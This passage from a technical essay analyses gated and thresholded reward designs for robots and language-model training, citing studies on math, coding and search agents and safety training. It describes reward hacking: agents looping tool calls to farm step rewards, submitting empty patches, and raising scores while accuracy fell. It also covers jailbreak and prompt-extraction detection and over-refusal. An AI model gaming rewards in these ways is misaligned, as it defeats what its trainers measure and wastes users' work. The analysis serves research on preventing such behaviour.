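Another remedy is to make the correction smaller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a robot jitters when it switches abruptly from the task action to the safest one available. Its method samples up to 200 candidate actions and, from those that are safe enough, picks the one closest to the task action. If the task action is a 10-degree right turn and right turns of up to 4 degrees are safe enough, the robot turns 4 degrees to the right, even if the safest action would be a sharp left.

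### Bonuses for getting out of danger

A designer may want to reward an agent for returning to safety so that it learns to recover, but this can give the agent a reason to enter danger. Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 for a delivery, loses 1 for each step in a danger zone and gets a bonus of 5 each time it leaves the zone. It gains 4 every two steps by stepping in and out, so over 100 steps it earns 200, twice the reward for a delivery.

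A potential-based bonus, like the impact measure for low-impact agents, removes this profit by charging for entry what it pays for exit. Suppose the potential $\Phi$ is −5 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere. The designer adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the robot loses 4.95 when it enters. It gets 5 when it leaves on the next step, which is worth 4.95 after discounting. The two cancel, so only the penalty of 1 for being in the zone remains, and each loop costs the robot 1. The same holds for longer stays, because every trip that starts and ends outside the zone has a total bonus of zero.

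The designer also has to decide what the potential should be after a run ends in a crash. If it is 0, the robot receives +5 when it crashes, which only cancels the −5 it received for entering the near-failure state. If the potential stays at −5, the robot never gets that +5, and the earlier −5 acts as an extra penalty for crashing. As with HPRS, safety still needs its own gate, constraint or penalty.

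Other designs make dangerous states unrewarding without using a potential function. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses one reward inside a safe range of flight conditions and another outside it. The outside reward encourages the aircraft to return, but large penalties keep that reward strongly negative until the aircraft does. A further penalty discourages rapid switching between commands.

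Daneshmand and colleagues give no task reward while the recovery policy is in control. If the task normally earns 1 per step and a recovery takes 20 steps, the robot misses out on a reward of 20. This works only if the task reward is usually positive, since a robot that normally loses reward at each step would gain from the pause, as with any gated penalty. In Recovery RL, the task policy keeps collecting reward during a recovery. If the recovery policy happens to move the robot towards its goal, the task policy can learn to trigger it on purpose, even without a bonus.

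## Gated rewards in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The policy is the model itself, each action adds a piece of text, and an episode is one answer or, for an agent with tools, one working session. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares them within the group:

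$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first.

Suppose a model samples four answers to a hard maths problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a tidy layout earns 0.1. All four are wrong but three are tidy, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the values of $A_i$ are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The model learns to be tidy as strongly as if a tidy layout earned 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. On hard problems most groups of answers are like this, so an easy reward can dominate training even if its weight is small.

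With a gate, layout earns a reward only when the answer is correct. If all four answers are wrong, they all earn 0, and the group has no effect on the model. If no answer is ever correct, the model learns nothing from either reward.

### Short answers and right answers

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the secondary reward a smaller weight with gating it. DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on competition maths, where an answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The length limit is easier to learn than correctness. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell.

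Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, a hard math competition, it changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. The gated version gave the length reward only for correct answers.

| Answer | Sum, length weight 1 | Sum, length weight 0.5 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
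| Right and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the sum already ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The gate makes a difference in groups where all the answers are wrong, because the sum still favours the short ones. This probably explains why the smaller weights had so little effect.

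Liu and colleagues also changed the algorithm from GRPO to GDPO. GRPO adds the rewards before comparing answers, which loses information. In a group of two answers with totals of 0 and 1, it assigns values of −0.71 and 0.71, and it assigns the same values if the totals are 0 and 2. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the second group gets −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the values across the whole training batch. The table gives the results for AIME and the average over all five maths tests.

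| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three of the other tests, and the average stayed the same. It helped overall only with GDPO. Both gated models wrote more over-long answers, as expected when brevity is the secondary goal. The gate also made the weights more useful, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

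An easy reward doesn't always need a gate. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, this cut the share of faulty programs on one test from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent, while the pass rate barely changed, from 65.8 to 65.6 per cent. Pass rates fell on all four tests with GDPO, by up to 3.3 points, but rose on three of the four with GRPO, so it isn't clear that the extra reward made programs less likely to be correct. The easy goal here is a step towards the hard one, because a program has to run before it can pass a test.

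### Gated Reward Accumulation

The problem gets worse when a model works through many steps, because small rewards for each step add up. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The model can run shell commands, edit files and search the web. It ends the session by submitting a patch, a set of changes to the code.

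| Reward | Values | Priority | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −2 for no submission, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that fails the tests, 10 for one that passes | 3 (highest) | 0 |
| Format of the action | 0.1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool call | 0.1 if it runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | none |
| Choice of tool | 0.2 for the shell, editor or submission, 0.1 for web search | 1 | none |

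Without a gate, each step can earn up to 0.4, so five good steps make up for never submitting a patch. Submitting one also ends the step rewards. An agent that can't solve the problem therefore earns the most reward by continuing to take steps, and the ungated model did so, repeating the same kind of text search until it reached the turn limit.

Gated Reward Accumulation sets lower-priority rewards to zero when a higher-priority reward misses its threshold. If the agent submits nothing or an empty patch, it gets only the −2 or −1 reward, no matter how many good steps it took. This gate applies to the whole trajectory, like the one that made the delivery robot take the detour. Within each step, the format reward also gates the two tool rewards.

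The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. A session counts as completed if the agent submits, and as changed if the agent modified the code before submitting.

| Training steps | Completed, gated | Changed, gated | Completed, ungated | Changed, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 67.0% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 79.0% | 22.2% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
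| 75 | 93.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 80.6% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The gate clearly prevented the collapse, but the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout the gated training. Most of the extra submissions were empty. The share of sessions ending with a submission that changed nothing rose from 28.0 per cent before training to 71.4 per cent after 75 steps. The gate is closed in those sessions, so the step rewards can't have caused the rise. The agent had learned to prefer a reward of −1 to one of −2, a difference that the step rewards had outweighed in the ungated version.

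On a second test, based on Linux kernel crashes, completion rose from 22 to 86 per cent and changes from 12 to 42 per cent, but the agent solved none of the problems.

Sun and colleagues' text and formula conflict on how to treat a reward exactly at the threshold. In the text, it passes, while in the formula, the lower-priority rewards are set to zero. The difference matters a great deal for the outcome reward, where 0 means a real patch that fails the tests. Under the formula, only a complete solution would pass the gate, and this model would almost never produce one. Their descriptions of the outcome thresholds they tried match the text, but the format gate works only under the formula, because an unreadable action scores 0 and the format threshold is also 0. A developer copying the method can avoid the problem by placing each threshold between two possible rewards, for instance by setting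 the outcome threshold to −0.5 and the format threshold to 0.05.

They also varied the outcome threshold. At −2 the gate is always open, and completions and changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. At 10 the step rewards count only when the agent solves the problem, and training progressed more slowly than at −1. So the step rewards help, provided they depend on the agent submitting something.

### Teaching a model when to search

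Rewards for using tools have the same weakness. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a reward model, which is a model that judges other models' answers. Theirs compares two long answers to a factual question and can look up evidence in Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature before it picks the better one. Its own training reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{correct}} > 0]\; R_{\text{tool}},$$

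where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for picking the right answer and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing the right tools. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the model stopped searching and guessed, and its accuracy fell. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched far too much because it could earn the tool reward even when its judgement was wrong. Doubling $\lambda$ with the gate in place made no significant difference. The average accuracies they report for this last comparison, 89.6 and 86.9 per cent, don't match the 91.3 per cent in their main results, so the changes in behaviour are better evidence than the scores.

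Their variants show how a gate can fail to protect the first tier. They describe $R_{\text{tool}}$ as 0 or 1, but the reward ranges they list fit a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, with $\lambda$ = 1, a correct judgement reached with the wrong tools earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong judgement. For correctness to stay first, the largest penalty from the lower tier must be smaller than the reward from the higher tier.

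*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a longer struggle to train a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's main reward was F1, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added a reward for basing answers on retrieved text and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

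When all the reward terms were added into one sum, the agent improved at first. Around step 500, it answered about 26.8 per cent of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had dropped to 19.9 per cent. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Suspecting that the length limit was cutting off long answers, Verma doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

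The repair was a smooth gate. If $F$ is the F1 score and $b$ the total of the four behaviour terms, the reward becomes

$$r = F + \frac{F}{1 + e^{-F}}\; b.$$

The factor in front of $b$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F$ = 0.5 and 0.73 at $F$ = 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

Verma prefers the smooth gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, since GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward. The better reason is that the smooth gate gives a gradual learning signal, so a half-right answer already earns some reward for good search habits.

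Three of the four behaviour terms are penalties, and the gate removes them when the answer is wrong, so the agent isn't penalized for making twenty pointless searches on a question it can't answer. The agent still has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose as long as $b$ stays above about −1.37. Below that, even a perfect answer earns less than 0, so a wrong answer would earn more.

Verma then changed the reward one part at a time:

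- With F1 alone, the agent searched excessively and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- With the plain sum, training survived but accuracy was worse and declined.
- With a constant multiplier in place of the gate, the results were the worst of all the changes to the reward's structure. A constant multiplier only shrinks the weights, so this supports Verma's view that the remedy is conditioning on correctness and not weaker penalties.

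The tests of individual terms are incomplete. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the search penalty at about step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because two evaluations of the same finished agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. That gap is larger than the fall that Verma attributes to hacking.

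Training on correctness alone made Hu and colleagues' judge search too little and Verma's agent search too much. A reward for correctness doesn't specify how a model should use its tools, so some second-tier reward is worth having in both cases.

### Correctness first or safety first

These designs put correctness or task completion first. That order makes sense when the secondary goals are brevity and search habits, but it does not address safety. Sun and colleagues' training environment lets dangerous commands run and deals with them afterwards, and none of the four rewards measures danger. Any shell command that runs earns the full 0.4. An agent that deleted someone's files while producing a working patch would still receive the reward of 10 and all its step rewards.

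Let $C$ be 1 if an answer is accurate and helpful and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. The reward is $C + CS$ if the gate puts correctness first and $S + SC$ if it puts safety first.

| Answer | Correctness first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 2 | 2 |
| Helpful but dangerous | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal, or a harmless mistake | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and dangerous | 0 | 0 |

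In a group that contains only dangerous answers and refusals, the first gate makes accurate dangerous answers more likely and the second makes refusals more likely.

When safety comes first, a model still earns more by answering a harmless request than by refusing it, since a helpful, safe answer earns 2 and a refusal earns 1. Unnecessary refusals come from uncertainty about whether a request is harmful. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$, and helping is unsafe only if the request is harmful. Helping then earns $2(1-p)$ on average, so the model should refuse when $p$ is above 0.5. If helpfulness earns 10 instead of 1, helping earns $11(1-p)$ on average, and the model should refuse only when $p$ is above about 0.91. The size of the helpfulness reward therefore affects how much risk the model accepts, as it did for the robot whose shortcut was only sometimes unsafe. A model that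 can tell harmful requests from harmless ones avoids most of this trade-off.

### Paying for safety only with the right reason

Most safety training scores only the final answer, so a model that refuses everything suspicious looks the same as one that recognises the threat. In *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026), the model writes a short plan, hidden from users, before it answers. The plan labels the request as harmless, a jailbreak (an attempt to trick the model into giving harmful help) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions, and states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. A program checks the plan against the known label of the training prompt.

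The reward has a gated part:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

Safety, leakage, plan quality, helpfulness and format each add a further weighted term outside the gate. The first tier is therefore threat recognition, and the gate controls how much reward a safe answer receives. Unlike the safety-first gate in the previous table, this one leaves helpfulness ungated.

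One entry looks wrong for a safety reward, because an unsafe answer earns more than a safe one after a wrong plan. The effect is small if the model usually labels requests correctly. If its label is right with probability $q$, a safe answer earns $2.5q - 0.5$ on average and an unsafe one $-2q$, so the safe answer earns more on average whenever $q$ is above about 0.11. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so if a jailbreak is disguised well enough that every sampled plan mislabels it, the gated part gives unsafe answers 0.5 more than safe ones. To reverse this, the ungated terms must give a safe answer an advantage of more than 0.5. Jampani and colleagues still find mislabelled threats among disguised prompts after training.

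They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 300 jailbreaks, 300 extraction attempts and 300 harmless requests.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Leaks | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Imitation of example plans and answers | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Reward for the answer only, no plan | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation before the answer | 18.9% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
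| Plan, with weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan, with gate | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

All the reinforcement-learning versions started from a model trained by imitation. Rewarding only the answer reduced harmful compliance but raised unnecessary refusals from 10.0 to 15.6 per cent, the shortcut Jampani and colleagues set out to prevent. With the gate, both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals fell, and the model labelled 72 per cent of threats correctly, up from 58 per cent with the weighted sum. The difference in leaks is only about two prompts out of 300.

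The gated reward puts more weight on safety than the weighted sum does, because it adds the bonus of 2 and the penalty of 2 to the same five kinds of reward. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, although Jampani and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the gate alone. A version with an equally large bonus for every safe answer, whatever the plan, would have separated the effect of the gate from that of the extra weight. The drop in unnecessary refusals does suggest that the gate matters, because the model trained only on its answers refused more.

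The gated figures are averages over three training runs. Single runs with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters showed the same trend, but reinforcement learning had less effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing harmful compliance from 30.8 to 27.0 per cent. All the tests used single messages, so they don't cover attackers who build up a request over a conversation. The training also depends on the safety scores, which a model can learn to exploit.

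### Firm limits and weighed values in OpenAI's Model Spec

A company can also publish its priorities in words. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

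According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Instructions count only within limits, so this doesn't put obedience above safety. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The Spec settles conflicts between instructions with rules it calls the chain of command. For instance, a developer could restrict a model to cooking questions and a user could then choose the recipe, but neither could move OpenAI's boundaries. This arrangement works like the action filter in thresholded learning.

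Harm minimisation requires the model to respect firm safety boundaries, which act as a hard gate, and to take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Consequences vary in size and likelihood, so the model has to judge how much they matter in each case. Faithfulness to intent also calls for judgement, since the model uses conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

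The Spec describes behaviour but doesn't specify the form of the training reward, so OpenAI could use either a gate or a large penalty to train a model to respect a firm boundary.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters most where a model must weigh considerations against each other, because it has no fixed rule to apply and has to learn from examples how much each one counts.

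## Thresholds set too low, too high or out of reach

With the gate at 0.99, the delivery robot chose policy B, a reasonable compromise. But the designer chose that threshold, and other values produce very different behavior.

| Threshold | Policies that pass | Choice | Safety | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A, B, C | C | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.99 | A, B | B | 0.99 | 40 |
| 0.995 | A | A | 0.999 | 10 |
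| 0.9995 | none | A | 0.999 | 10 |

Any threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.99 selects B, so a designer who writes 0.95 by mistake still gets B. A threshold of 0.90 leads to ten times as many accidents as B, and a threshold of 0.995 reduces earnings by three quarters.

The robot chooses A at a threshold of 0.995 because no other policy passes. It also chooses A at 0.9995, where no policy passes, because clipping then changes nothing and the robot maximises safety. Suppose training also produces a policy D, with a safety of 0.9991 and earnings of 1. At 0.995, A and D both pass, and the robot still chooses A because it earns more. At 0.9995, it switches to D and gives up nine tenths of its earnings to prevent one accident in 10,000 runs.

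### Too low: the robot spends its margin

Above the threshold, extra safety adds nothing to the robot's score, so the robot can exchange all of it for earnings. Take the robot with an adjustable speed $v$, which earns $100v$ per run with a safety of $1 - 0.1v^2$. It speeds up until its safety equals the threshold $t$:

$$v = \sqrt{10\,(1-t)}.$$

The robot earns 10 at a threshold of 0.999, 32 at 0.99, 45 at 0.98 and 100 at 0.90. In this example, any error in the threshold changes the robot's behaviour.

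An agent with only a few fixed policies can still use up its safety margin by mixing them, as the robot did at the street crossing. With a threshold of 0.995, the delivery robot can use B in four ninths of its runs and A in the rest. Its safety is then exactly 0.995 and its average earnings rise from 10 to about 23, but it has five times as many accidents as with A alone.

None of this is a malfunction. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) even treats unused tolerance as a shortcoming, and notes that two of its faster planning algorithms may leave a tiny amount unused. Trained agents sometimes stop well short of the limit, as LexiSafe's did when they used 50 to 65 per cent of their permitted cost on average, but the designer has no reason to count on that.

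One remedy is to add a buffer above the threshold. The gradient method of Tercan and Prabhu has an optional setting $b$ for this, which lets safety fall only while it is more than $b$ above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and $b$ = 0.005, the algorithm raises safety when it is below 0.99, tries to preserve it between 0.99 and 0.995, and lets the agent trade it for other objectives above 0.995. Tercan and Prabhu set $b$ to zero in their experiments, so they did not test how well a buffer works.

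Another remedy is to penalize the remaining risk. Suppose the robot ranks the policies that pass the gate by their earnings minus 1,000 times their accident rate. If the designer has mistakenly set the threshold at 0.90, C scores 0, B scores 30 and A scores 9, so the robot still chooses B. But if pay rises tenfold, the scores become 900 for C, 390 for B and 99 for A, and the robot chooses C. The penalty makes up for a threshold set too low only while pay stays close to what the designer expected.

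### Too high: the gate never opens

The table of four thresholds assumes that all three policies are already trained. A learning agent has to discover them, and a gate inside the reward can prevent this. If the agent never meets the safety condition, it receives no task reward and can't learn which actions earn it. During training, the agent also can't distinguish a threshold it hasn't reached yet from one that no policy could reach.

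If only one in a thousand of a language model's answers passes the gate, and its developers sample eight answers to each question, fewer than 1 per cent of these groups of eight will contain an answer that passes. The secondary rewards will therefore have almost no effect on training.

Verma calls this a cold start. The smooth gate on Verma's search agent worked because the agent got partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. An overlap of 0.1 opened the gate to 0.05, and 0.3 opened it to 0.17. If the overlap had been zero on almost every attempt, the gate would have blocked the other rewards too. Verma describes the gate as "a fix for reward hacking, not for cold start", and recommends training the model on examples first, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier tasks.

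Agents that fill in web forms face the same difficulty. If they earn a reward for every step, they may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. But an agent that fails every early attempt learns nothing from a reward given only for success. Verma therefore gates only secondary goals, such as efficiency. Penalties for unsafe or repeated actions always apply, and the agent earns credit for progress only if a program confirms that the page has changed as intended.

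A smooth gate can be too strict as well. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared systems that use language models to write complete training environments for simulated robots, including the rewards. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote ten environments for teaching the four-legged Ant robot to walk. Nine ran without errors, but none produced a policy that met the success criteria. Nine out of ten environments from the researchers' own system did.

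Several of Claude Code's Ant rewards multiplied forward speed by scores for posture. Leaving out the penalties, one of them was

$$r = 2.0\,v\,h\,u + 0.8\,u + 0.5\,h + 0.4\,z,$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is how well the robot faces the right way, $u$ is how upright it is and $z$ is a score for body height.

Suppose the three posture scores run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 1.7. If it makes a clumsy first attempt to walk at a speed of 0.5, and this halves $h$ and $u$, it earns 0.25 for moving and 1.05 for posture. The total of 1.30 is less than it earns by standing still. Without the gate, the same attempt would earn 1.0 for moving and 2.05 in total, so the reward would encourage further attempts.

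The gate causes this problem only because the robot also earns a posture reward outside the gate. If $vhu$ were the only term, standing still would earn nothing and even a clumsy step would earn more. This may be why multiplying objectives helped El Mabsout and colleagues' one-legged hopper, which earned almost nothing for standing still under their logic. A designer who gates movement by posture should check how much the robot can earn from posture alone.

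Je-Gal and colleagues identified the posture gates as a cause by reading the failed environments. They didn't remove the gates and retrain, and the rewards also heavily penalized falling and low body height. The gates probably contributed to the failures, but nobody has measured by how much.

They found a hard gate in a task where a robot arm had to lift an object. The reward for height started only after a yes-or-no test confirmed that the arm had grasped the object. Nine of Claude Code's ten environments for this task ran, and again none produced a successful policy. The researchers' own system succeeded in four of ten, so the task was difficult even with a better reward.

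### Out of reach: one tier blocks the rest

If no policy can reach a tier's threshold, the tiers below it count only in exact ties. Suppose the delivery robot ranks safety first, traffic rules second and earnings third. Its designer allows at most 0.01 rule violations per run, but roadworks force every route to average at least 0.05. Once the robot meets its safety threshold, it will give up any amount of earnings to get from 0.06 violations down to 0.05.

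A designer can look in advance for a threshold that no policy can meet together with the ones above it. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a thresholded problem can be broken into a series of constrained ones. The designer checks whether any policy meets the safety threshold, then whether any policy meets the safety and rules thresholds together, and so on until a check fails. With eight thresholds this takes at most eight checks, or four with a binary search. But each check requires solving a constrained problem, which may take a full training run.

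The designer must also decide what the agent should do when it can't meet every condition. Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier gradient method by Uchibe and Doya that ignores the most violated constraints until it finds a direction it can move in. They reject this method for ranked objectives because it takes no account of importance. It could ignore safety when safety is among the most violated constraints.

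Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider the same problem for AI assistants. Their system first removes every action that breaks an active constraint and then picks the most useful of those that remain. If none remain, or if the system can't tell whether an action is allowed, they propose that it do one of the following:

- ask the user for clarification;
- refuse;
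- say what it is uncertain about;
- ask for confirmation before acting;
- pass the decision to a person.

They treat these as ordinary actions that the system can choose. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files when the agent can't tell which have backups. If irreversible losses are forbidden, no deletion passes the filter, but the agent can still list the files and ask the user. Zhou, Chen and He also suggest letting an agent preview a plan that it isn't yet allowed to carry out.

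The paper presents a proposal without experiments. The proposal suits assistants better than moving machines, because a chatbot can wait for an answer but a drone needs a trained recovery policy. Fallbacks can also hide a badly set threshold, since an assistant whose constraints are too broad will constantly ask questions and refuse requests without ever breaking a rule. The paper therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside violations.

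### When conditions change

A threshold that was right in training can become wrong when the robot's surroundings change. The next table shows which policy the robot chooses under three rules as they change. The first rule is the usual threshold, a maximum accident rate of 0.01. The second, a tolerance, allows up to 0.009 more than the lowest attainable rate, and the third, a ratio, allows up to ten times the lowest attainable rate. The policies earn the same as before.

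| Conditions | Accident rates of A, B and C | Threshold | Tolerance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times safer | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | C | B | B |
| As in training | 0.001, 0.01, 0.10 | B | B | B |
| Twice as dangerous | 0.002, 0.02, 0.20 | A | A | B |
| Crowded street (adds 0.049 to each rate) | 0.05, 0.059, 0.149 | none passes, so A | B | C |

In the row for safer streets, the city becomes ten times safer, but a robot with a fixed threshold has as many accidents as before because it switches from B to C and uses the whole improvement to go faster. With a tolerance or a ratio, pedestrians get most of the benefit.

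The ratio works badly on the crowded street. The lowest attainable accident rate there is 0.05, so the limit is ten times that, 0.5, and the robot picks a policy that hits someone in about one run out of seven. The limit rises in proportion to the danger, which is wrong when the danger is already unacceptable. The ratio also fails when the lowest attainable rate is zero, because the limit is then zero too and the rule becomes strict priority.

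A designer can combine a tolerance with a fixed maximum. On the crowded street, no policy would meet a maximum of 0.01, so the robot would stay at the depot or call its operator. The tolerance would then apply only where the streets are safe enough for the robot to be out.

For assistants, Zhou, Chen and He recommend recording every version of the thresholds and revising them when new failures appear. A system that passed its tests may become unsafe as users change their behaviour and developers add tools. They also suggest testing with pairs of similar requests. For example, summarising a document is harmless if it belongs to the user, but may breach privacy if it contains someone else's data. If a system treats both requests alike, its constraint is either too loose for one or too strict for the other.

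### Tolerances that are too tight to use

A tolerance appeals to designers worried about unreachable thresholds, because the best attainable policy always meets it. However, it is hard to divide the tolerance among the decisions in a run.

Because losses can add up over a run, Wray and colleagues allow each decision only a small share of the total tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.009 and a discount factor of 0.99, that share is 0.00009. Suppose the robot finds one profitable shortcut that lowers its safety by 0.005. Taking it once would use just over half of the total tolerance, but the rule forbids it because the limit is set for an agent that might take a similar risk at every step.

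Tercan and Prabhu report that tolerances with a guarantee are generally too tight to allow what the user wants. They say Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein noticed this in 2015 and argued that the method can still be useful in practice with larger tolerances, although it then loses its guarantee. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda and colleagues also showed that the state-by-state method can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total tolerance.

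Pineda and colleagues also offer a better solution, which applies the tolerance to the whole run. It first finds the best attainable safety, then maximises earnings while keeping safety within the tolerance of that level, as the policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues does.

Miura and colleagues made this method faster by searching only the relevant states. It needs a model of the environment, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

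They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an optimal policy exists that always reaches its goal. They present this as an advantage over constrained problems, where a limit that is too tight may leave no solution. But they assume that never reaching the goal has an infinite cost on the top objective. This holds when the top objective is travel time, as in their racetrack problem, where avoiding unsafe places comes last. If safety comes first, the assumption fails, because a robot can avoid hitting anyone by staying in the depot. The designer would then have to add a deadline or some other penalty for not finishing.

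Expressing the tolerance as a percentage doesn't help much. Tercan and Prabhu consider a rule that accepts any action whose value is within a set percentage of the best. In their maze, a percentage large enough to allow a detour allows one at every step, so the agent may never reach its destination. The rule also fails when values are negative. If the best action has a value of −10 and the threshold is 90 per cent of that, the threshold is −9, and even the best action falls below it.

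### Partial credit and moving thresholds

Partial credit gives agents that come close to the threshold some of the secondary reward. This helps with a cold start, but it also rewards failures. *H²R* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. With the hard gate, a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of the working, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Two other versions also gave wrong answers some or all of the credit for working.

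| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high score for working |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The hard gate did best, whereas Verma preferred a smooth one. The two results are compatible because the hard-gated maths model ended up solving nearly half the questions, so its gate must have opened often enough for training to start without partial credit.

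The evidence from *H²R* is also weaker than it looks. The three accuracies correspond exactly to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46. If the test had 46 questions, the hard and soft gates differ by only two answers. The paper also counts a wrong answer as reward hacking whenever its working gets a high score, which would include a solution that is right until a slip in the last line.

Another option is to start with an easy threshold and tighten it. If an untrained robot usually passes people at 0.4 metres and the final gate is at 1 metre, the designer could first set the gate at 0.5 metres, wait until the robot regularly keeps that distance, and then raise the threshold in steps. Early on, the robot earns rewards for passing much too close to people, so this training belongs in a simulator. The robot may also pick up habits that it later has to unlearn.

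Verma recommends a related schedule for web agents that starts with a graded gate and switches to a hard gate once the agent sometimes succeeds. The suggestion is sensible but not established, since Verma gives no results for the schedule itself.

Dynamic thresholds adjust automatically during training. Tercan and Prabhu mention a version that Hayes, Howley and Mannion proposed in 2020 for problems with several agents, where the number of thresholds grows quickly. If each of ten agents has four ranked objectives, the designer has to set 30 thresholds, since each agent's last objective doesn't need one. The 2020 method is a heuristic, with no proof that it finds the right values.

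A rule that automatically lowers the threshold whenever the gate stays closed for too long is risky for a safety tier, because an agent that remains unsafe eventually gets an easier test. The designer can prevent this by fixing the final threshold in advance, based on acceptable risk, and using the rule only to control how fast the threshold approaches that value.

### Which mistake costs more

Designers rarely know exactly where the threshold should be. Suppose conditions on the street are harder than in training, and the robot needs a training safety between 0.990 and 0.999 to be safe enough outside. The designer considers every value in that range equally likely. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the required level is at most $t$. The loss is $a$ for each unit the threshold is too low and $b$ for each unit it is too high.

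Raising the threshold slightly helps if it is still too low, which has probability $1 - F(t)$, and otherwise hurts. The designer should keep raising it until the two effects balance, at $a\,(1 - F(t)) = b\,F(t)$, which gives

$$F(t) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

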